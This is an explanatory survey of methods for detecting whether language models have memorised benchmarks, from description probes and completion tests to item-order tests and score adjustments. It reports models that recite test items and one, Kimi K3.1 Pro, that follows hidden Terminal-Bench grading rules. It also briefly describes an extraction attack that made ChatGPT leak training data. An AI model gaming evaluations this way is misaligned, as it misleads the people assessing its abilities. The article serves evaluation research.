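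The models were right in 13 of 15 replies about a cost-of-living question from Britain's Office for National Statistics, 10 of 15 about a question from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, and 7 of 15 about one from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. They were right in none of the 45 replies about three questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey, and 20 of those replies credited the Pew Research Center. A model could guess the national statistics office from a question about living costs in Great Britain, and Pew is a natural guess for an American survey, so these replies are weak evidence that the models recognised anything.

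The models estimated the American figures fairly accurately even though they could not name the source. One of the three questions is about events in the past year, such as getting married or visiting an emergency room. The models' estimates were off by 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points on average, while guessing the same figure for every event would have been off by at least 9.4. The models may have learned the figures from the survey's tables or from other statistics.

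### Facts that a question cannot reach

A model can also memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on the rest. When each person had only one biography, always in the same words, a model could memorise the text and still fail almost completely on the questions. When the training data contained several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, the models could answer the questions.

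Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal representations to find out why. A model trained on varied biographies of each person attached facts such as a birthplace to the person's name. When it had seen only one biography per person, the model stored the birthplace as the continuation of all the preceding text, so the name alone was not enough to retrieve it.

Benchmark items resemble the single biographies. Copies of a test file usually have identical wording, so a model may be able to continue an item from its opening words without being able to answer a question about it. General facts about a benchmark are more like the varied biographies, because every paper that uses the benchmark describes it in its own words. A description probe is therefore better at detecting discussion of a benchmark than its test file, so a failed description is more surprising for a benchmark that hundreds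 of papers describe than for one that exists mainly as a file.

These experiments used synthetic text, which is less varied than the web. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewriting the biographies of some people made it easier to extract facts about others whose biographies appeared only once. A large model trained on varied text may therefore have fewer unreachable facts than the simplest version of the experiment suggests.

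### When the model declines

Developers train chat models to admit ignorance and often to avoid reciting their training data. This training can hide memorised text without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a way to make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chat assistant. It then produced text from its training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

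Doudkin tested how accurately models could give survey figures they had declined to recall. The first prompt named the survey, the round of interviews and the question, and allowed the answer "unknown". Three models received it ten times for each of six questions, and they declined all 180 times, saying they could not reliably recall the published figures. Doudkin then removed the option to decline and asked for their best recollection, twenty times per question. The two models that complied had average errors of 7.11 and 7.27 percentage points. Their errors had been 7.65 and 8.84 with a neutral prompt that asked only for an estimate.

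The models became more accurate when forced to recall figures they had just declined to give. Doudkin still sees at most a weak retrieval component, which the results cannot rule out. A model that recited the published tables would have had an error close to zero, but the forced prompt reduced the errors by only 0.54 and 1.57 points. The models also kept making their typical mistakes. In one survey, 3.9 per cent of respondents reported being the victim of a crime, but the estimate rose from 8.4 per cent with the neutral prompt to 10.1 per cent with the forced prompt. Doudkin concludes that the models may have recalled a rough national figure and adjusted it, but did not look up the table.

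Even this weak component is open to doubt. The forced prompt named the survey, so the model could have improved its estimate by using general knowledge of who takes part in it. The smaller gain is also no larger than some of the ordinary variation in the study. When Doudkin repeated one set of simulated interviews from start to finish, the error changed by about a point. But an average over six questions could hide good recall of one table and no recall of the others.

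Another test used unpublished figures. Doudkin calculated the life-event results for three demographic groups from the survey's raw data, choosing groups that differed strongly from the national average. Two models had errors of 3.2 and 4.9 points on the national figures, but their average error for these groups was 7.5 points. Repeating the national figures would have given an error of 7.0 points. This fits with the models relying on national figures they had learned, though small groups are harder to estimate in any case.

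The 180 refusals are the most important result for a description probe. They were apparently correct, because the models could not recite the tables, but the models had still learned something useful about the figures. "I don't know this benchmark" may likewise mean only that the model has no description it can give with confidence, which is why the protocol includes a prompt for a best guess.

### Hidden rules in Terminal-Bench

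The way of asking made a larger difference in a study of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks at a computer's command line and tests hidden from them check the results. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (Schaeffer and Räuker, 2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the study found that in 23.3 per cent of its attempts the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so.

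*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a replication, with one attempt per task. The researchers first let each model solve the tasks normally. In a separate test, they led it to list the instructions it had received. A model judge checked the list for hidden rules that the actual instructions did not contain.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 tasks |
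| Led to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 tasks |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. It doesn't give the range of notes allowed for each voice, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges, and they matched the hidden test. This suggests recall, though the model could have guessed at least some of the ranges, because music textbooks give standard ones for soprano, alto, tenor and bass.

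The model's behaviour on a task about radioactivity in food is harder to explain as guessing. While solving the task normally, the model considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to apply it, but left it out because it treated it as prohibited by its instructions. The task contains no such prohibition, and the answer without the correction passed the hidden test. Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the hidden rule.

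The counts are less certain than these examples because an automatic judge produced them. A model that has to list instructions may also invent plausible ones, some of which will match a hidden rule by chance. Kimi K3's count also rose, from one task to six, when the researchers led it to list its instructions. If Kimi K3 had not seen the tests, those six came from guesses or the judge's mistakes, and the same error rate would account for only a small part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 34.

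The difference between the two models also suggests when the newer one learned the additional rules. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably learned most of them in that later training. It could have read the tests, or it could have practised the tasks with reinforcement learning and discovered what the tests reward. In the second case, the model would have learned the rules without reading them or learning the benchmark's name.

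Watching Kimi K3.1 Pro work revealed no sign of hidden rules on 54 of 63 tasks. The more direct method found them on about half of the tasks, and there is no reason to think it found them all. A description probe can also miss hidden rules, and it uses a weaker cue than either method. A model might give an ordinary description of Terminal-Bench, or none, and still apply the hidden rules once it sees a task.

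### How much a failure should change the estimate

A hypothetical example shows how little a failed description may mean. Suppose that half of a group of models are contaminated with a benchmark. The probe gives a positive result for 30 per cent of the contaminated models and for 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
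| 500 contaminated models | 150 | 350 |
| 500 uncontaminated models | 25 | 475 |

Of the 825 models with a negative result, 350 are contaminated:

$$
P(\text{contaminated}\mid\text{negative})=\frac{0.5\times 0.70}{0.5\times 0.70+0.5\times 0.95}=\frac{350}{825}\approx 0.42
$$

The negative result lowered the probability of contamination only from 50 to 42 per cent. A positive result would have raised it to 86 per cent, because 150 of the 175 positive results come from contaminated models. The probe can therefore give strong evidence when it succeeds but little when it fails.

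The probability before the probe matters as well. A negative result would lower it from 90 per cent to 87, or from 10 per cent to about 8. The starting figure might be as high as 90 per cent if, for example, the test file had been on popular websites for years. A researcher who reports that a model is "probably clean" after a failed description may have believed so before the probe.

Repeating the probe helps less if the results are not independent. Three independent negative results would lower the probability of contamination in the example from 50 to 29 per cent. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of the contaminated models never saw the benchmark's name beside its items and fail every time, while the other 40 per cent succeed in three runs out of four. The detection rate for a single run is still 30 per cent. If the same 5 per cent of uncontaminated models give a false positive every time,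 three negative results leave the probability at 39 per cent, and further runs hardly change it. Repetition reduces the effect of random variation in the answers, but it cannot reveal contamination in models that never learned to connect the name with the items.

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent is too low for a famous benchmark, since many uncontaminated models can describe it from papers alone. Suppose that 90 per cent of contaminated models and 80 per cent of uncontaminated ones give a good description. If the probability of contamination starts at 50 per cent, a good description raises it only to 53 per cent, but a failure lowers it to 33 per cent. Failure is therefore more informative than success, but it is also unusual enough that the researcher should check whether the prompt worked.

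### Testing the probe on known cases

A positive control is a benchmark that the researcher knows was in the model's training data. If the prompt produces good descriptions of such benchmarks, its failure with another benchmark is stronger evidence that the model has not memorised it. If the prompt fails with the controls too, the prompt itself may be the problem, and the results show almost nothing about the other benchmark.

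Li and Flanigan's prompts failed such a control when they elicited none of the task examples in Alpaca's fine-tuning data. Zeng and Rudzicz's probe had no comparable check. Eight models denied knowing either game, and it would have been useful to ask them about poker in the same words. If a model had denied knowing poker too, that would have shown that the prompt discouraged it from answering. But poker is so well known that a correct answer would not have shown that the prompt could elicit knowledge of a little-known research environment.

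A good control is about as well known as the benchmark under study, has a similar age and format, and entered the training data in a similar way. The last condition is the hardest to meet. For example, a benchmark that the model learned from papers is a poor control for one that it may have learned from a test file that doesn't name it.

Open models with published training data, such as Olmo 3, provide the clearest controls, because researchers can search the data for both the benchmark's items and its name. For commercial models, a developer's statements sometimes help. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8K's training split, so GPT-4 should be able to describe the benchmark. But its training data probably also included papers about GSM8K, so a correct description would not show that the probe can detect training on the items alone.

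A researcher can also create a control by continuing the training of an open model, as *DCR* did. The researcher could train one copy on an invented benchmark with its name, a second on the same items without the name, and others on paraphrases and translations. Asking every copy to describe the benchmark would then give a detection rate for each way items reach a model, although a commercial model with different later training may behave differently.

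A small set of controls leaves the detection rate uncertain. If the probe succeeds with ten controls out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate still extends down to 69 per cent. At that rate, with the same 5 per cent false-positive rate and a starting probability of 50 per cent, a negative result would leave a 25 per cent chance of contamination. A detection rate of 90 per cent would leave a chance of about 10 per cent. Both are much lower than 42 per cent, but they apply only if the controls resemble the case in question.

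The kind of failure matters too. A refusal after a prompt that discourages guessing is the weakest evidence, because the model may not have attempted an answer. A best guess that gets prominent facts wrong is stronger evidence, particularly if the model gets the same kinds of fact right for the controls. If the model describes something else with the same name, as GPT-4.1 did with Liar's Bar, the researcher should try again with a less ambiguous cue.

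A useful report of a failed description also includes how often the same prompts succeeded on other benchmarks. The failure is easier to interpret if, for example, the model correctly described nine of ten equally obscure benchmarks from its training data with identical prompts and settings. Even then, the result mainly shows what the model can recall from a name. To find out whether the model has memorised the benchmark's items, the researcher needs to show it parts of them.

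## Tests that ask for the test items themselves

An item-recall test shows a model part of a benchmark item and asks it to supply the rest. It can detect contamination even if the model never learned the benchmark's name, because the visible part of the item can serve as the cue. A correct answer is weaker evidence of contamination when the hidden part is easier to guess. The parts researchers have hidden vary widely in how easy they are to guess. They include the end of a news story, a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the secret string that solves a hacking puzzle and the official fix for a software bug.

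### Completing an item with and without the name

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, drew ten random items from each of 14 splits of seven public datasets and kept only the beginning of each item. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to finish the items under two prompts. In the guided prompt, they named the dataset and the split and told the model to finish the item exactly as it appears there. In the general prompt, they asked only for a suitable continuation. Both prompts included the item's label if it had one, such as "positive" for a film review.

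One item comes from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs used to test whether a model can tell if the second sentence follows from the first. The first part of this pair describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." Under the guided prompt, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which is the pair's second sentence in the dataset. Under the general prompt, it wrote a 15-word sentence that also put the cat at the top of the tree after the chase.

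Golchin and Surdeanu scored the completions with two measures of overlap. BLEURT is a trained model that rates how close two texts are in meaning. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is

$$
\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\times\text{length of shared series}}{\text{length of reference}+\text{length of completion}}
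$$

GPT-4's longer sentence about the cat contains five of the original's six words in the same order, so it scores 10/21, or about 0.48. An ordinary paraphrase can therefore get a fairly high score, which is why the method compares two prompts instead of setting a fixed threshold.

For each split, Golchin and Surdeanu compared the average score with and without the dataset's name in the prompt. Because ten items is a small sample, they used a bootstrap test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. They drew ten results from the original ten, allowing repeats, and did this 10,000 times to see how consistently the prompt with the name scored higher. They flagged a split if the p-value was 0.05 or lower. On the test split of AG News, a collection of news stories, naming the dataset significantly raised GPT-4's average ROUGE-L score, from 0.16 to 0.37. On the test split of Yelp's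 restaurant and business reviews, the average rose only from 0.15 to 0.16.

Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain a significant improvement, because the prompts differ only in the name of the dataset and split. But a model familiar with the dataset can also use the name to work out what style to write in. In the WNLI example, the second sentence repeats the end of the first and replaces "it" with one of the animals. A model that knows this pattern could produce the exact sentence without having memorised it. When they changed the label to "not entailment", GPT-4 wrote "The dog waited at the top", which follows the same pattern.

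The GPT-3.5 results also suggest that naming the dataset can increase a completion's overlap with the original text even when the model doesn't recall the item. Two experts read the completions and found signs of contamination in only one of the 14 splits. The ROUGE-L test missed that split and flagged six others, so it agreed with the experts on half of them. At this threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one false alarm in 14 tests on average. Weak memorisation of the items might explain some of the six, but knowledge of the datasets' style is at least as likely an explanation.

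Golchin and Surdeanu's better method uses GPT-4 as a judge. It flags a split if at least one of the ten completions matches the original exactly, or at least two match it nearly exactly. This method agreed with the experts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5, giving the reported accuracy of 92 to 100 per cent. The experts had applied the same rule to the same completions, so the figure measures how closely GPT-4's judgements match theirs, not how often the method is right about the training data. For GPT-3.5, the judge flagged no splits, so a method that always answered "not contaminated" would have had the same accuracy.

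They also tested the method by training GPT-3.5 further on parts of three datasets that had shown no sign of contamination. The model then completed at least one item from each dataset exactly, which shows that the method can work. However, the training text gave the dataset's title and split with each item, as the guided prompt does. A model trained on a test file without those labels might do worse under that prompt, so it makes sense to count exact matches under the general prompt too.

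Individual completions can be much more convincing than the averages. GPT-4 finished a film review from IMDB with about 90 words that matched the original, including the rows of dots the reviewer had typed in place of names, and familiarity with film reviews can't explain such a match. It is less clear where GPT-4 learned the text, since a review or news story can appear on many pages unrelated to the dataset.

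A sample of ten items can easily miss partial memorisation. If a model has memorised a share *f* of a split, the chance that ten random items include at least one memorised item is $1-(1-f)^{10}$. If the model has memorised 5 per cent of the split, that chance is only 40 per cent. A sample of 60 items would raise it to 95 per cent with little extra work.

In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) applied a prefix-completion test to their own benchmark of 3,466 illustrated questions from Korean civil service, technical and academic examinations. They conclude that the test reduces concern about contamination but cannot rule out exposure to the source documents or to near-duplicates. To build the benchmark, they started with 68,214 questions, ran four models one after another, and removed every question that any of the models answered correctly. This probably removed many questions whose answers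 those models had memorised, so a clean result on the remaining questions is weak evidence about the examinations as a whole.

Refusals complicate completion tests as much as they complicate description probes. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried the earlier request for a dataset's "first instances", GPT-4 gave general features of each dataset but no real items for any of the 14 splits. They suspect that filters against reproducing copyrighted text caused this. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether the model will continue similar text that is free to copy.

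### Guessing a hidden wrong answer

Completing a question may show only that a model has memorised the question. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hid one wrong option in each multiple-choice question, left the correct answer visible and asked the model to fill in the missing option, which is harder to work out than missing question text.

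A wrong option, or distractor, is hard to deduce because a question has far more possible incorrect answers than correct ones. One MMLU question asks how rubella causes abnormalities in a foetus. A model with medical knowledge can work out that the virus crosses the placenta, but it has no comparable way to work out which false explanation the question's author chose or how the author worded it.

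Some wrong options are easier to guess than others, so Deng and colleagues removed questions that had options such as "yes", "no" or mathematical symbols, and questions whose options closely resembled one another. On the remaining MMLU questions, ChatGPT reproduced the exact hidden option 52 per cent of the time and GPT-4 57 per cent. Neither model exceeded 12 per cent on any of the five other benchmarks. GPT-4 was the more capable model but the two scores were similar, so Deng and colleagues infer that the task does not rely heavily on advanced reasoning.

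A match rate of more than half is striking, but not every match is surprising. One question asks which option is *not* a nonstate actor that threatens the United States, and the correct answer is China. ChatGPT correctly filled in the hidden option, "Drug traffickers". Anyone writing that question would need a few threatening groups that are not states, and drug traffickers would be an obvious choice. Without testing ChatGPT on new questions of the same kind, it is impossible to know how many of the matches were guesses like this.

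After Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, it filled in nearly every hidden answer option correctly. The method can therefore detect a thoroughly contaminated model, but the experiment does not measure how often a clean model would guess correctly.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. Llama 2 13B almost never guessed the hidden MMLU option, and Mistral 7B did so 1 per cent of the time. But Deng and colleagues report that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer to the question whatever the instructions were. A model that does this hasn't followed the prompt, so its score doesn't show what it has memorised.

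A second version of the test hides an important word in the question, such as "fortune" in a question about where fortune cookies originated. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, Anthropic's Claude-instant-1 found the missing word 22 per cent of the time. When the prompt also gave the web address of the question's source, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Many of these sources are Wikipedia pages, whose addresses usually contain the name of the subject, so the address itself may have revealed the missing word.

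*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing control by running the hidden-option test on new multiple-choice questions as well as on three existing benchmarks. The new questions came from the paper's system, FLAME, which uses language models to write questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the hidden option much more often on the existing benchmarks than on the new questions, which Islam and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that the models were trained on those benchmarks.

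The models also guessed some hidden options in the new questions, which had never been published. Islam and colleagues suspect that patterns in the options helped. They kept only questions whose options were numbers, mathematical expressions or at most five words long, so that exact matches would be meaningful. They also showed the models every option before the hidden one. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 30, 40 is an obvious guess. Deng and colleagues had excluded mathematical symbols to avoid this problem.

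The new questions show that the guess rate is above zero, but not what it is for the older benchmarks. People may write more predictable distractors than FLAME's, which would produce the same gap without any memorisation. The bias could also run the other way, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the FLAME questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and a model may guess its own distractors more easily than those written by people. A fairer control would be new questions in the same format, written by the people who wrote the older benchmark.

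### Recalling flags

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player analyses a program to find a secret string called the flag. Flags suit a recall test because they are usually too long and arbitrary to guess. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only the written description of each challenge, without the program to analyse, and asked for the flag.

The test used 27 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and 61 from NYU-CTF, a harder collection. An exact match required the whole flag, and a partial match required at least four consecutive characters of it.

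| Model | picoCTF, exact | picoCTF, partial | NYU-CTF, exact | NYU-CTF, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 7.4% | 25.9% | 0% | At most 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 25.9% | 0% | At most 3.3% |
| Codex | 0% | 18.5% | 0% | At most 3.3% |

The 7.4 per cent is two flags out of 27. Two complete flags are excellent evidence that Opus 4.7 had memorised those answers, but they give only a rough estimate of how many it had memorised (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 23 per cent). For NYU-CTF, zero out of 61 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, so the exact matches alone do not prove that models have memorised more of picoCTF than of NYU-CTF.

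The partial matches differ more clearly: seven out of 27 for Opus 4.7 on picoCTF, and no more than two out of 61 on NYU-CTF. But they are weaker evidence of recall, because flags often contain a phrase related to the puzzle, and a model that guesses a likely phrase from the description may get four characters right. Anyone repeating the test should ignore the fixed opening that all picoCTF flags share, and ask for the flags of some unpublished challenges to measure the rate of lucky guesses.

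Asking a model for the flag has an advantage over asking it to complete the text of a question, because the flag is the answer that earns the point. Yax and colleagues' experiment with puzzles showed that a model can predict a question's text very well without having learned its answer. But many people publish solutions to old challenges, so a model that recites a flag may have learned it from a blog post without having seen the benchmark's own files. The source matters if the researcher wants to know what was in the training data, but it makes little difference to whether the model could cheat on that challenge.

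### Recalling fixes from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's statement of 23 February 2026 on SWE-bench Verified relied on the adaptive questioning described earlier, in which GPT-5 tried to extract the details of each task from another model. Because the questioner can change its approach after each failure, its successes do not show how often a model would recall a task under ordinary test conditions.

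A model that recites a fix perfectly may have learned it from somewhere other than the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that each task is based on a problem report on the code-sharing site GitHub, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The official fixes are part of those projects' public history, so a model trained on that history could recall a fix without having seen SWE-bench. Similarly, a model can recite an MMLU question from the practice website where it first appeared.

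Faulty tests provide another way to look for recall. OpenAI began investigating the benchmark after progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that reject correct solutions.

Such a test might require a function name that the task description never mentions. A model that passes has either made the same arbitrary choice as the project's developers or known about it beforehand. The pass is then evidence of memorisation, as it was when Kimi K3.1 Pro followed hidden rules in Terminal-Bench, and the researcher does not have to ask the model about the benchmark. But the required choice must be arbitrary, because a pass shows very little if most programmers would pick the same name.

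OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks are also broken. Some of those tasks might still help detect memorisation, even though they are no longer useful for measuring ability.

### Methods that ask the model nothing

Other methods don't rely on a model's answers, so refusals and misunderstood instructions don't affect them. The researcher measures the probability the model assigns to a text, or searches the training data directly. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, compares several of these methods and points out that each requires something often unavailable.

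Likelihood tests use the probability that a model assigns to each token of an item. A model usually finds text from its training data less surprising than similar new text. One common score looks only at the most surprising tokens:

$$
s_k(x)=\frac{1}{|L_k|}\sum_{i\in L_k}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})
$$

Here $L_k$ contains the *k* per cent of tokens in the text *x* that the model gives the lowest probabilities. An unfamiliar text is likely to include a few very improbable words, while a memorised text should include fewer, so a higher score suggests that the model was exposed to the text in training.

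Comparable text that the model has not seen is hard to find. Braun cites Duan and colleagues, who tested such scores on models of various sizes using training text and held-out text from the same collection. The scores did barely better than chance. Studies that report better results often compare older text with newer text. Das and colleagues showed that a classifier can separate such sets well without using the model, because the topics and style have changed. Combining weak signals from a whole dataset works better than judging single items, but the comparison text still has to match.

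The item-order test of Oren and colleagues avoids the need for comparison text. Most benchmark files list their items in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other, but a model that did may have learned which item follows which. The researcher measures the probability of the whole file in its original order, then shuffles the items *m* times and measures it again each time. A simple version of the p-value is

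$$
p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles at least as probable as the original}}{1+m}
$$

If the original order beats all 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01. A model that never saw the file would produce a result this extreme at most once in 100 tests. This guarantee holds whatever the items are about and however predictable they are, because the shuffled files contain the same text. None of the question-and-answer tests above has a comparable guarantee.

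The guarantee holds only if the original order is arbitrary. If the benchmark's creators sorted the items by topic or difficulty, an uncontaminated model might also assign that order a higher probability. The guarantee also covers only false positives. Braun notes that the test cannot detect contamination that reached the model as paraphrases, in another format or one item at a time. The researcher also needs the model's probabilities for a supplied text, which many commercial services do not provide.

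Canary strings don't help with benchmarks already circulating without one. They also spread to pages that contain no test items, as the Gemini 3 Pro case showed.

Of these methods, only searching the training data can identify the documents that leaked. Deng and colleagues did this for The Pile and C4, two public text collections used to train many open models. For each benchmark question, they retrieved up to ten of the best-matching documents. Volunteers then checked a sample of 100 questions from seven benchmarks and judged 23 to be contaminated.

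Braun looked for signs of familiarity in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The method requires access to the model's parameters and a set of comparable items that the model has not seen. It did not detect contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Braun's one apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after allowing for uncertainty in the method's correction. It remains an open question whether models have a detectable internal signal of familiarity.

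The table compares the description probe with the main alternatives. "Items" means the benchmark's actual questions or tasks.

| Method | Evidence needed | What a positive result can establish | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description probe | The benchmark's name, a list of facts about it and control benchmarks | Exposure to text about the benchmark | The model may know the benchmark only from papers, or know its items but not its name |
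| Guided completion | A random sample of items | Retention of the items that the model completes | Some endings are predictable, especially to a model that knows the format |
| Hidden-option guessing | Multiple-choice items and new questions in the same style | Retention of the options, from the benchmark or its source | Some wrong options are easy to guess |
| Flag recall | Challenges with long, arbitrary answers | Retention of those answers | Partial matches can be lucky guesses, and samples are small |
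| Adaptive questioning about fixes | Tasks, official fixes and a second model to ask questions | Retention of particular fixes | The questioner may leak details, or the model may know the fix from the original project |
| Likelihood test | Token probabilities and comparable unseen text | Usually only weak evidence of exposure | The two sets of text may differ in topic, style or date |
| Item-order test | Token probabilities and the file in its original order | Training on the file in that order, with a known limit on false positives | It misses reworded, reordered and isolated items |
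| Canary string | A unique string in the files from the start | Exposure to text containing the string | The string can spread without the items, and the items without the string |
| Search of training data | The training data itself | Presence of the items, and where they came from | It misses many paraphrases and does not measure retention |

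## Whether remembering the benchmark explains the score

A model that can recite a test item might have solved it anyway. To find out how much of a score comes from memory, researchers have to estimate what the model would have scored without that memory. Zhang and colleagues retrained small models without the item, but this is impractical for a commercial model. Researchers instead leave out the tasks the model remembers, count them as wrong, or change them so that the memory no longer helps.

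### Leaving out the remembered tasks

The title-only audit in *FrontierOR* produced a list of remembered papers for each model, which makes it possible to compare scores with and without those papers' tasks. Each of the benchmark's 180 tasks describes a planning problem in ordinary prose, and the model writes a program to solve it. The program then runs on five large sets of data, called instances. The benchmark compares the results with those of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on three measures:

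- **Feasibility:** the share of instances on which the program finds a solution that obeys all the constraints within an hour.
- **Solution quality:** the share on which the solution is also no more than 1 per cent worse than Gurobi's.
- **Quality–time efficiency:** the share on which the program also takes no longer than Gurobi.

The judge flagged a paper if the model gave accurate details that the title was unlikely to suggest. It flagged 103 papers for Claude Fable 5, 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (the second most), and none for Qwen3-Coder-Plus.

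Leaving out the 103 flagged tasks hardly changed Fable 5's scores. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Measure | All 180 tasks | The 77 unflagged tasks | The 103 flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.69 | 0.67 | about 0.70 |
| Solution quality | 0.60 | 0.57 | about 0.62 |
| Quality–time efficiency | 0.39 | 0.42 | about 0.37 |

If Fable 5 owed much of its score to remembering the papers, it should have done far better on the flagged tasks than on the others. It did slightly better on two measures and slightly worse on the third. But the groups are small, and if a program tends to succeed or fail on all five instances of a task together, the margin of error on the difference in solution quality is about 14 percentage points. The comparison is evidence against a very large effect of memory, but not against a moderate one.

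The flagged tasks may also differ in difficulty from the others. A model is more likely to remember a famous paper, and famous papers may deal with harder problems. In that case, the two groups could still score the same even if memory raised the scores on the flagged tasks by 10 points. Quality–time efficiency is especially hard to compare because it depends on how fast Gurobi is. On the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks, Fable 5's efficiency rises to 0.51, even though its feasibility and solution quality fall, because Gurobi uses nearly all its time on most of them. A few more such tasks in the unflagged group could explain Fable 5's higher efficiency there.

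Other models' scores help to separate the effect of memory from that of task difficulty. FrontierOR also removed every task that the judge had flagged for any model, which left 74. The removed tasks were the 103 flagged for Fable 5 and three others. Qwen3-Coder-Plus had no flagged papers, yet its solution quality fell from 0.13 to 0.09 on the remaining tasks, which suggests that they are somewhat harder. Fable 5 lost 3 points of solution quality, and the other 11 models lost 3.6 on average. Fable 5 therefore lost no more than models that remembered few of the papers, which is better evidence than its scores alone that its memory of them contributed little, although weak models have fewer points to lose.

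One likely reason is that a model that remembers an algorithm, unlike one that remembers an answer, still has to write a correct and fast program for data it has not seen. FrontierOR reports that its own implementations of the source papers' algorithms reached 0.79 for solution quality and 0.63 for efficiency. A model that remembered every algorithm and implemented it well should come close to those figures, but Fable 5 was far below them even on the flagged tasks.

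Some knowledge from the papers may still help. In another experiment, five strong models received the mathematical formulation of 50 problems along with the usual description. The average scores barely changed, but Fable 5's solution quality rose from 0.50 to 0.60 and its efficiency from 0.34 to 0.44. Part of this may be chance, since GPT-5.3-Codex's efficiency fell from 0.28 to 0.20 with the same help. If the gain is real, Fable 5 would benefit from remembering a formulation while it works on a task. The audit does not show whether Fable 5 remembers formulations at that point, because the audit used the paper's title as a cue and the task descriptions leave it out.

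### Giving no credit for remembered items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes a harsher adjustment to the scores of four base models on 20 benchmarks. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and a new question, then cutting off its output once it has answered. In this study, the researchers let the model continue up to a length limit. A base model will then write more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether those questions were real test items that had not appeared in the prompt.

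Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote many questions that matched real benchmark questions. After answering one OpenBookQA question, the model continued through the test set in order, and 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the originals completely. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it answered one problem and then wrote out the next four with their official solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original file.

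A benchmark item counts as reproduced only if a single generated item contains the whole question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Capitalisation and spacing may differ, but the wording must match. For HumanEval, the code must match the official solution, so a different working program does not count. By this rule, ERNIE reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 per cent.

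The researchers then calculated an Anti-Hack score by counting every reproduced item as wrong while keeping it in the total. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's model lost 1.5, and Tencent's lost 1.3.

Memory did not necessarily add 16.6 points to ERNIE's average, because the model could have solved some of the reproduced items without it. Let *S* be the original score, *L* the share of items that the model reproduced, *a* its accuracy on those items, and *c* the accuracy it would have had on them without memorising them. Then

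$$
\text{Anti-Hack score}=S-La,\qquad \text{score without memory}=S-L(a-c)
$$

The two are equal only if *c* is zero, that is, if the model could not have solved any reproduced item by itself. Otherwise the adjustment subtracts *Lc* too much. *Lc* is clearly large for OpenBookQA. DeepSeek's model reproduced none of the questions and still scored 95.8 per cent, so it is hard to believe that ERNIE's ability is closer to its Anti-Hack score of 14.2.

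The published figures are enough to calculate ERNIE's accuracy separately for the items it reproduced and for the rest, which would give a better estimate.

| Benchmark | Share reproduced | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on reproduced items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92.4% | 86.5% |
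| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76.1% | 50.2% |

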